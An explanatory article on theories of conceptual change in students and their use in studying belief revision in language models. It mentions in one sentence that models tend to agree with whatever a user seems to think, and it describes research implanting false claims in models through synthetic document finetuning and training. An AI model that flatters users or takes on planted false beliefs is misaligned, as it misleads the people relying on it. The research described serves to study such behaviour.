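# Conceptual change theories and belief revision in language models

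## What conceptual change is, and what it means for a language model to hold a belief

Conceptual change is the revision of the concepts a person uses to understand a subject. Research on it took off in the early 1980s, when several studies found that physics students held mistaken ideas that persisted despite teaching that contradicted them (Sherin, Krakowski and Lee, *Some Assembly Required*, 2012). Theories of conceptual change are attempts to explain how people revise what they already think when new information conflicts with it, and why they often don't. Since 2025, some computer scientists have borrowed these theories to predict or design how language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, handle conflicting information.

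### Learning that Australia has winter in July

Suppose someone wrongly thinks that summer comes because the Earth is then nearer the Sun. The mistake is common and understandable, since a fire feels hotter from close by. According to NOAA's *Why does Earth have Seasons?*, a school reading from the US ocean and weather agency, the Earth is closest to the Sun in January, at 91.4 million miles, and farthest in July, at 94.5 million. The seasons occur because the Earth's axis is tilted 23.45 degrees and always points the same way, so the northern half gets more direct sunlight in June and the southern half in December. Now a friend tells this person that Australia has winter in July.

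The person might add the fact to what they already know. If they had assumed that July is warm everywhere, they will have to give that claim up. This is belief revision, which means giving up or altering a held claim because new information conflicts with it. Belief revision can leave concepts unchanged. The person may drop "July is warm everywhere", still think that distance causes summer, and treat Australia as an exception. Conceptual change would go further and alter what kind of thing the word "season" stands for. For the distance theorist, a season is something the whole planet has at once, depending on where it is in its orbit. Under the tilt explanation, a season belongs to a hemisphere and depends on how directly sunlight strikes it.

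The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Theory-Theory of Concepts* describes concepts as the mental representations that people use to sort things, draw inferences and build explanations. On one strong version of that account, a concept gets its identity from its place in a theory, so a large enough change in the theory changes the concept itself, not just people's opinions about it. When physicists stopped thinking of atoms as the smallest indivisible bits of matter and began to describe their parts, they arguably ended up with a new concept of an atom.

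The line is less settled than these examples suggest. In *Three Types of Conceptual Change*, Chi distinguishes learners who lack knowledge and add it from learners whose knowledge is correct but has gaps to fill. Chi's subtitle lists belief revision as one of the three types of conceptual change, while many other writers reserve "conceptual change" for deep and difficult learning. In *What changes in conceptual change*, diSessa and Sherin (1998) describe that contrast between deep and mundane learning as the standard picture, then argue against it. The narrower usage is more convenient for comparing people with machines, because researchers who adopt it can report that a claim has changed without having to show that a concept has.

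Sherin, Krakowski and Lee drew on 54 interviews with middle-school students, all of which began by asking why it is warmer in summer and colder in winter. A girl they call Jill gave the distance explanation, and the interviewer then asked whether she had heard that Australia has summer during the American winter. She had not, and she reasoned that the whole Earth must have summer together, suggesting that Australia's position might give it "weird seasons". Angela gave the same explanation confidently, although she already knew about Australia's seasons because she had been due to travel there. When the interviewer mentioned Australia, she laughed nervously and said, "I need another picture." She started a new drawing, tried to bring in the Earth's daily spin, and finally admitted that she did not understand it. William, who also gave the distance explanation, readily agreed that when it is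 winter in Chicago it is summer somewhere else. He gave China as an example, though it is also in the northern hemisphere, and showed no sign of seeing a problem for his explanation.

*Accommodation of a Scientific Conception* (Posner, Strike and colleagues, 1982) supplied the terms that most later writers use for such cases. Assimilation is dealing with new information using the concepts one already has. Jill assimilated when she kept her idea of a moving Earth and made Australia fit it. Accommodation is replacing or reorganising central concepts because the existing ones cannot handle the new information. Angela got only partway to accommodation. She gave up her explanation, which is belief revision, but had nothing to replace it with. In the theory of Posner and colleagues, accommodation usually requires both dissatisfaction with the old conception and a new one that the learner finds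 intelligible, plausible and fruitful. William neither assimilated nor accommodated, because he never noticed a conflict. Sherin and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate patterns of reasoning and make no claim about how common each pattern is.

The terms "assimilation" and "accommodation" come from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who held that children's thinking passes through a fixed series of stages, the last starting at around eleven or twelve. Posner and colleagues say in a footnote that they borrow the terms without committing to his theories. Most people who write about assimilation and accommodation in machines borrow the terms second-hand, so evidence against Piaget's stages does not count against their work.

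### What a language model is, and where it can meet a contradiction

A language model takes in a piece of text, called a prompt, and computes how likely each possible next word is. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the prompt "New Orleans is in". A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a very low one. To write a longer answer, the program picks a likely word, adds it to the end of the text and runs the calculation again. The model actually works with tokens, which are often parts of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers of calculation, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. A very large set of stored numbers, called weights, determines what each layer does.

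Training sets the model's weights. In pre-training, a computer shows the model the beginning of a passage, compares its prediction with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more probable. It repeats this over a large part of the internet. Fine-tuning follows, on a much smaller scale. In one common form, people rate several answers to the same prompt, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they rated higher.

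Parametric knowledge is what a model can answer from its weights, or parameters, alone. Context is the text a model receives at the time of use, including the question and any supplied passages. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, follow an earlier classification of knowledge conflicts: the context may contradict the parametric knowledge, two passages in the context may contradict each other, or the parametric knowledge may itself be inconsistent.

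A contradiction can reach a model in three ways. A user can put it in the prompt, such as by pasting in an article claiming that the whole Earth has summer in July. This doesn't change the weights, so the next conversation starts without it. A developer can also put it in further training data. In synthetic document finetuning, researchers generate thousands of documents, such as news stories and textbook pages, that all present a chosen claim as true, and train the model on them. This changes the weights and therefore affects every later conversation. Finally, the contradiction can arise in an external memory, a store of text outside the model from which another program copies passages into the prompt. The memory affects the model only through the prompt, but it outlasts the conversation, so the system needs a rule for what to do when a new note contradicts an old one. None of these is quite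 like a person hearing about Australia, because a person may remember a single sentence for life.

### When researchers say that a model believes something

Some critics think the word "belief" doesn't apply to language models, because they only predict sequences of words. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system's training rewards with how the system manages to do it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and in the process they came to track the truth about many things. The reply shows only that a model could have something like beliefs, and researchers have looked for three kinds of evidence that models do.

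One test of belief is whether a model answers consistently when a question is reworded. Sun and colleagues count a claim as part of a model's parametric belief only if the model gives the same answer to every version of the question and rejects the conflicting answers. This strictness is reasonable because models tend to agree with whatever a user seems to think, so a "yes" to a single question may be very weak evidence of belief.

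Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned the same idea into a measurement. They took 500 cases in each of three fields: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players who might be the hidden villain in the party game Werewolf, and social science experiments whose results the model had to forecast. For every case they asked 16 questions. Some asked how probable the thing was. Others asked for a decision, such as whether to order a test, or whether to take a bet at stated odds. They then supposed that all 16 answers reflect one hidden number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision the assumed relation was

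logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(z), with β greater than 0,

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). A higher degree of belief must therefore always make "yes" more likely, while α and β, which differ from question to question, fix the point at which the model switches and how sharply it does so.

Smolin and Wilder estimated z from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put 80 to 95 per cent of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. These models also shifted their switching point when the same choice was presented in a different form, and often required more confidence to act when the action was called a bet. Giving the hidden state two dimensions did not detectably improve the predictions. These results are fairly strong evidence that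 the concept of belief is useful for predicting what capable models do, at least for one-off decisions about uncertain cases. They provide little evidence about how models give up beliefs, and Smolin and Wilder warn against assuming that models form beliefs or respond to evidence by the mechanisms people use.

In the same study, Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case several times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each stretch of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case depended on which stretch of reasoning came before. This raises the question of what has the belief, so it makes sense to distinguish the model (the weights) from an instance of it (the weights together with a particular text in the context). A passage in the prompt may change what an instance asserts without changing the model.

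Another sign of belief is that the model uses the claim in related reasoning. A model that had really adopted the distance theory should give bad advice about skiing in New Zealand in July, even if nobody had mentioned the Earth's orbit. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested models for roughly this kind of use after implanting claims in them. They also examined how well the claims stood up to challenge and how the models represented them internally. The results of these tests sometimes conflict. One model, trained on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, used the law to solve physics problems but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text containing it. There is no yes-or-no answer to whether that model "believed" the law.

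Researchers can also look for beliefs inside the model with a probe, a small separate program that receives some of the model's internal numbers, without the text that produced them, and predicts whether the sentence was true. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined some probes that scored over 80 per cent on a set of common facts. The score fell to between 40 and 60 per cent once the set included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", so the probes had not detected truth in general. Partly for this reason, Herrmann and Levinstein propose that a belief-like representation should meet four conditions together. It should be accurate on questions the model ought to be able to answer, coherent across rewordings and logical combinations, consistent from one subject to another, and used by the model in producing its output.

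Internal evidence matters most when training has shaped the behaviour that researchers want to interpret. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a model to treat any statement in a marked part of its prompt as its own knowledge. Before this training, the model sometimes went along with a false statement but almost always mentioned where it came from, which looks more like following an instruction than believing. Training can remove this attribution, but the model might have learned only to stop mentioning the source, so Sutradhar and Roger also checked whether words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in its internal activity. They say that by "believes" they mean "behaves as if it believes". Model belief is best understood in the same way, as shorthand for a claim that a model asserts consistently and uses in related reasoning,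 with no implication about experience.

### Describing models and advising their designers

The descriptive question of whether theories of human conceptual change fit what language models do is separate from the normative question of whether models should behave as the theories say, and answering one does not settle the other. Jill's reply about weird seasons is a very human way to protect an idea, but nobody would want to build it into a machine for that reason. An engineer could also design a memory system around accommodation and find that it works well, even though no ordinary model does anything of the kind.

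The two questions are easily confused, even in research on people. *Beyond Evidence-Based*, an article in *Frontline Learning Research*, argues that ideas about how people should think have made the study of conceptual change and belief revision less productive. Models add a further difficulty because the right response depends on the task. Sun and colleagues, who take their notion of plausibility from the conceptual change literature, gave models passages that contradicted the models' parametric knowledge. Some tasks required the model to answer from the passage alone, and others required it to ignore the passage. A model that let a plausible passage override its parametric knowledge would be right in the first kind of task and wrong in the second.

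Evidence about people comes from interviews, ratings of how plausible an explanation seems, and controlled experiments, while evidence about models comes from contradictory prompts, further training, and long runs with a memory attached. Formal models of belief apply in principle to both. An interview shows how someone reasons, but the questions help to shape that reasoning. Kelly, another of the pupils whom Sherin and colleagues describe, moved from the distance explanation to one about which side of the Earth faces the Sun after the interviewer asked her to mark on her own drawing where she would be in summer and winter. The interviewer cannot return Kelly to the start and leave out that request, but a researcher can do this with a language model as often as they like, and can also inspect every number inside it. However, economists can draw out what people really think by paying them for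 accurate forecasts, whereas a model, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, cannot receive the money.

The amount of exposure also differs. A pupil in these interviews heard about Australia in a sentence or two, which is closest to a model with one contradictory passage in its prompt. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents to implant each claim, and no experiment on people has used anything comparable.

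## The 1982 theory of accommodation and the interviews behind it

The college students Posner and colleagues interviewed had been given much more contradictory evidence than a sentence about winter in Australia. They had completed a whole unit on Einstein's special theory of relativity, and at least one of them still maintained that time passes at the same rate everywhere. Posner and colleagues thought that research on such misconceptions still lacked a theory of how people replace their central concepts with incompatible ones, so they turned to the philosophy of science for one.

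### Kuhn, Lakatos and the rational learner

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, had argued that scientists do most of their work inside a paradigm, a set of central commitments that defines their problems, their methods and what counts as a solution. Occasionally a paradigm runs into trouble and scientists replace it, which Kuhn called a scientific revolution. The philosopher Imre Lakatos gave a similar account, in which scientists protect the "hard core" of a research programme from conflicting findings, and no single result refutes it. In his view, a programme degenerates when it keeps generating problems it seems unable to solve.

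Posner and colleagues applied these ideas to the individual learner. Assimilation corresponds to ordinary work within a paradigm, and accommodation to a revolution. Wittmann's *Using resource graphs to represent conceptual change* describes the result as a Kuhnian paradigm shift inside one person. Posner and colleagues took from Lakatos the idea that people judge a central concept more by how well it handles problems than by whether its next prediction comes true.

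The theory's main commitment is that learning is a rational activity. Posner and colleagues mean that people learn an idea by understanding it and accepting it because it makes sense given the evidence they have. Acquiring a set of correct answers doesn't count as learning. Kuhn's work is an odd source of support for this claim. Arabatzis and Kindi point out that if old and new scientific concepts refer to completely different things, as Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend held, it is hard to explain how scientists could rationally move from one theory to another.

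Posner and colleagues get around the difficulty by assuming that many concepts survive even a major upheaval, and that some of these guide the choice of what replaces the rest. They call the guiding concepts a conceptual ecology, a phrase borrowed from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. diSessa (2014) notes in *A History of Conceptual Change Research* that Toulmin opposed Kuhn and thought of a science as a loose population of concepts that are logically ordered only in places. The theory therefore combines Kuhn's revolutions with a mind organised more as Toulmin imagined.

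### The four conditions

According to Posner and colleagues, most cases of accommodation meet four conditions. One is dissatisfaction with the existing conception. People rarely make a large change to their concepts while they believe a small one will be enough, so they must first have collected some unsolved puzzles and stopped believing that their present concepts will solve them.

The new conception must also be intelligible. At a shallow level this means knowing what the words and symbols mean, but a person also has to build a coherent picture of what the theory claims. Special relativity, for example, has two postulates: the laws of physics are the same for everyone moving at a constant velocity, and light in a vacuum has the same speed for everyone, however its source moves. Most students can imagine a world in which either postulate holds, but imagining one in which both hold is much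 harder, because lengths and times would then depend on who measures them. A student who can't imagine such a world may still apply the formulas correctly, and both student and teacher may then mistake the student's grasp of the parts for an understanding of the whole theory.

A third condition is initial plausibility, a term that later researchers have defined in several other ways. In the 1982 theory, it means how well a person expects a new conception to fit into their conceptual ecology. The new idea should seem able to solve the problems that the old one couldn't, and it should be consistent with what else the person knows. Before the twentieth century, for instance, many physicists were reluctant to believe geologists about the age of the Earth because no known process could have kept the Sun burning for so long. Their doubts were reasonable but mistaken. Plausibility in this sense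 depends on what a person already knows and does not guarantee truth.

Finally, the new conception should be fruitful, meaning that it should suggest new questions and extend to new areas.

Whether an idea meets these conditions depends on the person's conceptual ecology, in which Posner and colleagues identify five features. The first is anomalies, since the way an old idea failed affects what can replace it. The second is the analogies and metaphors that help people make sense of a new idea. The third is epistemological commitments, which include standards for what counts as an explanation in a given field and more general preferences for theories that are economical and not ad hoc. The fourth is metaphysical beliefs about what the world is ultimately like, such as how orderly it is or whether there is one absolute time. No experiment refutes these beliefs directly. The fifth is other knowledge,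 including rival concepts that might serve the same purpose.

A new idea can become initially plausible in five ways:

- it agrees with the person's metaphysical beliefs and epistemological commitments;
- it agrees with other theories or facts they accept;
- it agrees with their past experience;
- they can form an image of it that matches their sense of what the world could be like;
- it solves a problem they know they have.

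The tilt explanation of the seasons does well on most of these. It fits what people know about globes, they can picture it with a lamp and a ball, and it explains why Australia's seasons are the reverse of those in the north. Relativity fails on the first because it conflicts with students' fundamental assumptions. Posner and colleagues believed that this conflict explained more of their students' difficulties than anything else on the list.

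### The interviews on special relativity

The students were taking a self-paced introductory physics course without calculus. Posner and colleagues also interviewed several physics instructors. Each person thought aloud while working on two problems and gave reasons at every stage. The interviewers did not try to correct answers that conflicted with relativity.

The first problem concerned a light clock, a standard imaginary device in which a pulse of light crosses back and forth between two mirrors and each crossing is a tick. If the mirrors are a distance L apart and c is the speed of light, someone travelling with the clock finds that a crossing takes L/c. Someone who sees the clock move sideways at speed v sees the light follow a longer, slanting path. If the crossing takes a time t for this second observer, Pythagoras' theorem gives

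(ct)² = L² + (vt)², so t = (L/c) / √(1 − v²/c²).

Under Einstein's second postulate, light travels at the same speed for both observers, so the moving clock ticks more slowly for the second observer. When the clock moves at six-tenths of the speed of light, each tick takes 1.25 times as long. People would ordinarily expect the slanting light to travel faster, as a ball thrown across a moving train does for someone on the platform, in which case both observers would agree about the time.

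The other problem was about synchronising clocks that are far apart. In one explanation the interviewees read, E moves past A towards B. As E passes A, both set their clocks to zero and send B a signal. B allows for the time the signal took to arrive and sets a third clock to match, yet when E reaches B, E's clock is behind. Suppose, for example, that light takes three seconds to get from A to B and E travels at six-tenths of the speed of light. When E arrives, B's clock reads five seconds and E's reads four. For E, however, B's clock ran slow, gaining only 3.2 seconds during E's four, but it had a head start of 1.8 seconds. E and B disagree about which distant events happen at the same time, and under relativity neither view is more correct than the other.

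After attempting this problem, the interviewees read explanations from two points of view and repeated them back. ON, a student new to relativity, gave a fluent account but did not compare it with her own attempt at the problem. ET was an instructor who had taught physics for years but never relativity. His account was halting and incomplete, and he said afterwards that he had been looking for anything that would help him sort out his own ideas. Posner and colleagues take ET to be the one who was using the explanation to think, although ON would have done better on a memory test.

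Another student, CP, was committed to absolute time. "Time only goes at one rate, right?" she asked, when the problem required two clocks to show different readings. After she had read the derivation, the interviewer asked what she made of the results. She replied that they didn't mean very much, and compared them to potential energy, which depends on where one chooses to put zero. A book on a shelf has a different potential energy depending on whether height is measured from the floor or the street, but the book itself is the same. The analogy let CP accept the clock readings and still believe in absolute time. It fails because moving the zero leaves the difference between two energies unchanged, whereas relativity changes the time between two events. Posner and colleagues classify her reply as assimilation. They think her commitment to absolute time was so strong that accommodation was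 less attractive.

SL was a tutor on the course, and his assimilation was more sophisticated. He accepted that moving rods measure shorter and moving clocks run slower, but he felt that the rods themselves had not changed, only "the way I'm looking at them". He thought that someone travelling with the rod had slightly more right to say what was really happening to it. Posner and colleagues trace these views to a Newtonian belief that objects have fixed properties such as length. To protect this belief, SL had to assume that the shortening was a matter of perception and that the slow clocks had some mechanical explanation, although he couldn't say what it was. Relativity is inconsistent with these assumptions.

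The outcome was different with HU. He had wrongly concluded that two cameras would take conflicting pictures of the same pair of clocks at the instant they passed each other. In fact, the same light reaches both cameras at that moment, so they must record the same readings. When the interviewer asked whether the conflict bothered him, HU said it had at first, but that he tended to go along with scientific data. He gave the example of the meson, a short-lived particle that lasts longer in experiments than Newtonian physics predicts. Relativity predicts the correct lifetime, so "what can you do?" he said. HU's simple view that theories come from experimental evidence made relativity plausible to him, but his tolerance for strange results also kept him from noticing his mistake about the cameras.

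Later research suggests another explanation of CP's and SL's answers. Scherr, in *An investigation of student understanding of basic concepts in special relativity*, found that many students do not think of a reference frame as a system of observers who all assign the same time to an event. When they hear that the time of an event depends on the frame, they think this means that signals from the event reach people in different places at different times. Like CP's analogy, this interpretation preserves absolute time, but it may come from misunderstanding a term rather than from a deep belief about the world. If so, the theory was not intelligible to the students, and they would need a better explanation of reference frames rather than an argument against their metaphysics. The interviews can't show which diagnosis is right for CP or SL.

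### Why contrary evidence so often fails

In the theory, an anomaly is something a person expects to be able to assimilate but cannot. A finding may contradict someone's concepts without being an anomaly for them. For example, William readily agreed that it is summer elsewhere when it is winter in Chicago, so this was not an anomaly for him.

Posner and colleagues regard accommodation as the hardest response, and so the least likely, even when people notice an anomaly. People have four easier options. They can reject the theory behind the observation, as someone might distrust a telescope. They can decide that the finding is irrelevant to their conception. They can keep it separate from their other beliefs, on the grounds that science isn't about the real world. Or they can try to assimilate it, as CP and SL did. Later researchers distinguish seven responses in all.

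For a finding to make students dissatisfied, all of the following must hold:

- they understand why it is anomalous;
- they believe that they need to reconcile it with what they already think;
- they want to reduce the inconsistencies among their beliefs;
- they see that their attempts to assimilate it do not work.

If each of these four conditions held independently for half of a class, only one student in sixteen would meet them all. The course materials included videotapes of two experiments, but Posner and colleagues found little sign that students were aware of any anomaly, with HU the clearest exception. One reason is that most such experiments make sense only to someone who already understands the theory behind the measurements.

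Einstein is also an awkward case for the theory. Posner and colleagues count special relativity among the scientific changes that came mainly from fundamental assumptions, in this case Einstein's insistence on simple and natural premises, and less from findings that existing physics could not explain. Dissatisfaction can still be a general condition only if it includes unhappiness with an inelegant theory, which few beginners feel. Posner and colleagues accept that students who do not share Einstein's standards therefore have no rational basis for adopting relativity and will have to take it on the authority of a book or a teacher. They ask whether an introductory course can realistically aim at accommodation. Their suggestions for those who want to try include problems and laboratory work designed to create conflict, and a teacher who challenges students' attempts to explain the conflict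 away. They leave open whether any of this works.

Posner and colleagues say it would be too simple to treat the four conditions as steps taken in order. Accommodation is radical in its result, but a student is likely to reach it gradually. The student may accept a few claims of the new theory first and adjust other ideas later, as the implications become clear. Students who have accepted Einstein's two postulates often become less committed to them when they see what the postulates imply. The interviews suggested to Posner and colleagues a process of "much fumbling about, many false starts and mistakes, and frequent reversals of direction". Kuhn, by contrast, compared scientific revolutions to the sudden switch from seeing a duck in a drawing to seeing a rabbit. If accommodation is gradual, a single test may misclassify a student who is partway through it.

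### What a few think-aloud interviews can establish

One interview, CP's, is enough to show that a student can finish the unit and read the derivation without giving up absolute time. SL is an even stronger example because he was teaching the course. Interviews like these also show the reasons behind people's answers, which a written test marked right or wrong would not show.

Posner and colleagues do not report how many people they interviewed or how many reasoned like CP, so we cannot tell how common these reactions are. They spoke to the students after the unit, so they did not watch anyone's concepts change, and none of the three main cases is a clear example of completed accommodation. They quote no student on fruitfulness and instead list the uses of relativity to professionals, from particle accelerators to astronomy. The interviews are good evidence of how people resist a new theory,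 but Posner and colleagues present them as illustrations, and the claim that accommodation requires the four conditions rests almost entirely on the philosophy of science.

The explanation of CP is also circular. Posner and colleagues say that she assimilated because her commitment to absolute time was strong, but their evidence for its strength is that she kept defending it in the same conversation. A proper test would measure students' commitments before the course and then check whether these predict who accommodates. CP may also have thought of the potential energy analogy on the spot because someone asked her to explain herself, rather than having believed it beforehand. *Why "Conceptual Ecology" Is a Good Idea* (diSessa, 2002) argues more generally that naive theories never appear directly in what people say, so researchers have to infer them, and that researchers rarely define "concept"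 well enough to check the inference. Posner and colleagues make this harder to check by treating "commitments", "concepts" and "conceptions" as equivalent terms.

### The objection that the theory is too cold

The best-known criticism is about the learner's motives. Pintrich, Marx and Boyle (1993), in *Beyond Cold Conceptual Change*, call the theory "cold" because it describes students as if they were scientists trying to make sense of the world. Scientists belong to a community that expects them to care about consistency, whereas a student may care more about finishing the worksheet, getting a good grade or impressing a friend. Pintrich and colleagues propose that students' goals, their interest, the value they place on a task, their confidence in their abilities and their sense of control over their learning all affect whether they do the mental work that accommodation requires. The classroom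 in turn affects these motives and beliefs. If a teacher presents a striking anomaly but grades students against each other and demands one right answer by the end of the hour, students have good reason to settle on an answer quickly and stop thinking.

The supporting evidence concerns the link between motivation and effortful thinking, and some of it is experimental. Pintrich and colleagues describe a study in which Graham and Golan led some elementary school pupils to focus on the task and others to focus on how they compared with other people. The two groups recalled rhyming words equally well, but the task-focused pupils remembered more when the test required them to process meaning. Much of the other evidence is correlational and relies on students' own reports of how they study. Pintrich and colleagues' criticism, though persuasive, also depends on a further link to conceptual change,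 and they acknowledged in 1993 that there was virtually no research on it.

Posner and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They wrote in 1982 that calling learning rational was a claim about what learning is, not about what it depends on, and that motives and feelings might well matter. According to diSessa, they regarded the theory as epistemology, not as a psychological model or a recipe for teaching, although many educators used it as a recipe. This defence covers the definition of learning but not the four conditions, which are meant to predict when accommodation is likely and are therefore claims about what it depends on. The theory also already includes a motive, students' desire to reduce inconsistencies among their beliefs, but doesn't explain where it comes from.

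Strike and Posner had conceded the main point a year before the criticism appeared, in their 1992 chapter "A revisionist theory of conceptual change", published in *Philosophy of science, cognitive psychology, and educational theory and practice*. Pintrich and colleagues quote a passage in which Strike and Posner say that a conceptual ecology has to include motives and goals, and their social and institutional sources. Later versions of the theory also allowed for knowledge that people cannot put into words and, as Wittmann reports, for changes that happen without the thinker's awareness.

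The revised theory is more realistic but harder to test. In the original version, CP's resistance had one specific cause, her belief in absolute time. Once the ecology includes motives, institutions and tacit knowledge, her resistance could equally come from boredom, from a course that rewarded correct answers, or from a feeling about time that she couldn't express. Widening the ecology does not provide the means the theory needs to tell these causes apart.

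*Beyond Evidence-Based Belief Formation* makes the more radical objection that researchers keep asking why students hold on to misconceptions despite contrary evidence, as though giving them up were normal. It argues that there is little reason to think people evolved to follow the rules of good reasoning. Instead, it offers a theory that starts from action and habit and gives a central role to how useful an idea is. On this view, CP's behaviour needs no special explanation, because the idea of absolute time had worked for her at every speed she had travelled.

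Other researchers kept the four conditions and built on them. Lombardi, Sinatra and colleagues (2024) describe how Dole and Sinatra, struck by the call to move beyond cold conceptual change, combined the 1982 theory with a model of persuasion from social psychology. Dole and Sinatra published the resulting Cognitive Reconstruction of Knowledge Model in 1998.

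## Interviews with children and students about how prior concepts are organised

Posner and colleagues described the conditions under which a learner replaces a central concept, but not how the learner's concepts fit together before the lesson. Carey (1986), in *Cognitive Science and Science Education*, reports how students draw the forces on a tossed coin while it is still rising. Even those with a year of college physics draw two arrows, one for gravity and one for a larger upward force left over from the throw. Physicists draw only gravity, because nothing pushes the coin upwards once it has left the hand.

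On a view like Stella Vosniadou and William Brewer's, these students have something close to a theory of motion, in which a throw puts force into the coin and the force gradually runs out. Michelene Chi would say that they have misclassified force as a substance that objects contain. Andrea diSessa thinks that students often have no settled opinion about such a coin and answer from whatever everyday intuitions the question brings to mind. Depending on who is right, a teacher would have to overturn the students' theory, get them to reclassify force, or teach them when each intuition applies.

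### Learning new concepts by means of old ones

All three accounts face a paradox that Carey set out in 1986. People understand something new by relating it to what they already know, but a science student doesn't yet have the concepts that a lesson is supposed to provide, so it is unclear how the student can understand the lesson. Carey illustrates the role of prior knowledge with a passage by Bransford and Johnson about popping balloons, a closed window and a broken string. The passage makes sense with a picture of a man serenading a woman in a tall building, with balloons holding up his loudspeaker. Readers who never saw the picture found the passage fairly incomprehensible and remembered very little of it. The picture helps because everyone already has the concept of a serenade.

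Carey argues that students make sense of what they are taught using their own ideas about the world, so what they understand often isn't what the teacher meant. In one study she describes, young children thought that people need a brain for thinking and dreaming but not for breathing or sneezing. Pupils in one fifth-grade class that had just spent two weeks on the brain and nervous system were as likely to think this as pupils who had not.

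Old ideas interfere more with learning when they differ more from the new ones. Students who believe that heavy objects fall faster than light ones may mean the same by "heavy" and "faster" as a physicist does, in which case they only need to revise a belief. Carey contrasts this with the change from Aristotle's physics to Galileo's. For Aristotle, "motion" included growth and decay, and a falling stone moved in a fundamentally different way from a thrown one. Galileo dropped that distinction and drew a new one, between average speed and speed at an instant. Some of Aristotle's claims cannot be translated into Galileo's terms. Carey suspects that most successful science learning involves this stronger kind of change, but she offers no criteria for recognising it in a particular student.

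### Children's models of the Earth

Vosniadou and Brewer (1992), in *Mental models of the earth*, studied what happens when children who see flat ground around them learn that the Earth is a sphere. They interviewed 60 children at an elementary school in Urbana, Illinois, 20 each from the first, third and fifth grades, with average ages of about seven, ten and eleven. Each child answered 48 questions about astronomy, some by drawing, in an individual interview that lasted 30 to 45 minutes.

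Some of the questions were factual, such as what shape the Earth is, and a child could answer them from memory. Vosniadou (1989), in *Knowledge Acquisition in Observational Astronomy*, calls others generative. An example is whether someone who walked for many days would reach the end of the Earth, which a teacher is unlikely to have covered. All but one of the youngest children said the Earth was round or a circle, yet 60 per cent of that group also said it had an edge. Similarly, 30 per cent thought a man standing at the bottom of the Earth would fall off, but 75 per cent thought a ball he dropped would fall away from it.

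Vosniadou and Brewer listed the models a child might have and worked out how someone who used each model consistently would answer. They then compared these patterns with the children's actual answers, and put children who fitted no pattern into a mixed category. Dean, in *How Children Learn the Earth Isn't Flat*, gives the counts:

| Model | Where people live | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere | All around the outside | 23 |
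| Hollow sphere | On flat ground inside the ball | 12 |
| Dual Earth | On a flat Earth, with a second, round Earth in the sky | 8 |
| Flattened sphere | On the flat top or bottom of a ball | 4 |
| Disc | On a flat disc that one could fall off | 1 |
| Rectangle | On a flat rectangle that one could fall off | 1 |
| Mixed or unclear | No consistent answer | 11 |

Only two children described a simple flat Earth, while 24 had a model that blended a flat Earth with the sphere they had been taught. Vosniadou and Brewer attribute these blends to two assumptions that children make from everyday experience, that the ground is flat and that unsupported things fall. Children with a dual-Earth model keep both assumptions and add a round Earth in the sky. Children with a hollow-Earth model accept that the Earth can float in space but still think that people need flat ground under them, so they place the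 ground inside the sphere, an idea that adults presumably hadn't taught them. Children understand the spherical Earth only once they have reinterpreted both assumptions.

The framework theory of conceptual change holds that a few basic assumptions, which children rarely state, limit the models they can build. If the theory is right, when a teacher corrects a child's model but not the assumptions behind it, the child will often form another compromise between those assumptions and what the teacher said.

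Vosniadou and Brewer (1994), in *Mental Models of the Day/Night Cycle*, tested the theory on the same children. A child who believes in a flat Earth rooted in the ground should find it hard to think of the Earth as spinning, and so should explain night in some other way. Vosniadou and Brewer classified the explanations of night without looking at each child's model of the Earth, and found a coherent explanation for 38 of the 60. Of the 23 children who believed in a spherical Earth, 13 explained night by the Earth's turning, while none who believed in a flat or dual Earth did. All 13 described the Earth as turning end over end, about an axis through the equator, and many placed the Moon on the far side. They seem to have kept the idea that something goes down at night, but replaced a sinking Sun with a tipping Earth. Only one of the 60 children gave essentially the scientific explanation.

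This is better evidence than the counts of Earth shapes, because the theory predicted one set of answers from another. But age may account for part of the match. Thirteen of the 20 youngest children explained night purely from everyday experience, compared with three of the 40 older ones, and young children are less likely to have heard that the Earth is a sphere or that it spins. The coding was also lenient in places. A child who said that the Earth moves but explained night by the Sun going down still counted as consistent, because the child might imagine the Earth shaking or turning very slowly.

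### Whether the questions produced the models

According to Vosniadou, the interviewers also asked children who had drawn the Earth round why it is flat where we live. A child who knows that the ground only looks flat has to contradict an adult to say so, while one who has never thought about it has to invent a way for the Earth to be both round and flat. Saying that people live inside the ball would work. The word "earth" can also mean soil or ground, which might lead a child to talk about two Earths.

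Later experiments suggest that this worry is justified. When researchers compared the methods, drawings and open questions each increased the apparent number of naive models. Children who chose from ready-made answers and three-dimensional models gave more correct answers, but more of them were inconsistent. *Is the world round or flat?* describes a similar test of 59 children aged six to eight and 33 adults, in which even the youngest children preferred the scientific answers. In other interviews, the researchers gave children a globe to think with, and none said that people could fall off the Earth. Critics conclude that children know more than Vosniadou and Brewer believed, and that the interviews themselves created many of the naive models.

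Vosniadou's distinction between factual and generative questions suggests a reply. Recognising the right answer in a list is easier than using it to solve a new problem, and a globe shows the child where the outside surface is. *Understanding the earth* reports that she and her colleagues have also found the same models in several cultures, though this is weaker evidence if they asked similar questions everywhere.

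The counts probably overstate how many children arrived at the interview with a hollow or dual Earth already in mind. Vosniadou and Brewer can accept this, because they say that people usually construct mental models on the spot. Their theory requires only that the same assumptions constrain whatever a child constructs. Preschool children are the best group in which to look for those assumptions, since they have had the least teaching, but the evidence from them is modest. Vosniadou reports that 42 per cent of four- to five-year-olds drew some kind of flat Earth.

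### Concepts in the wrong category

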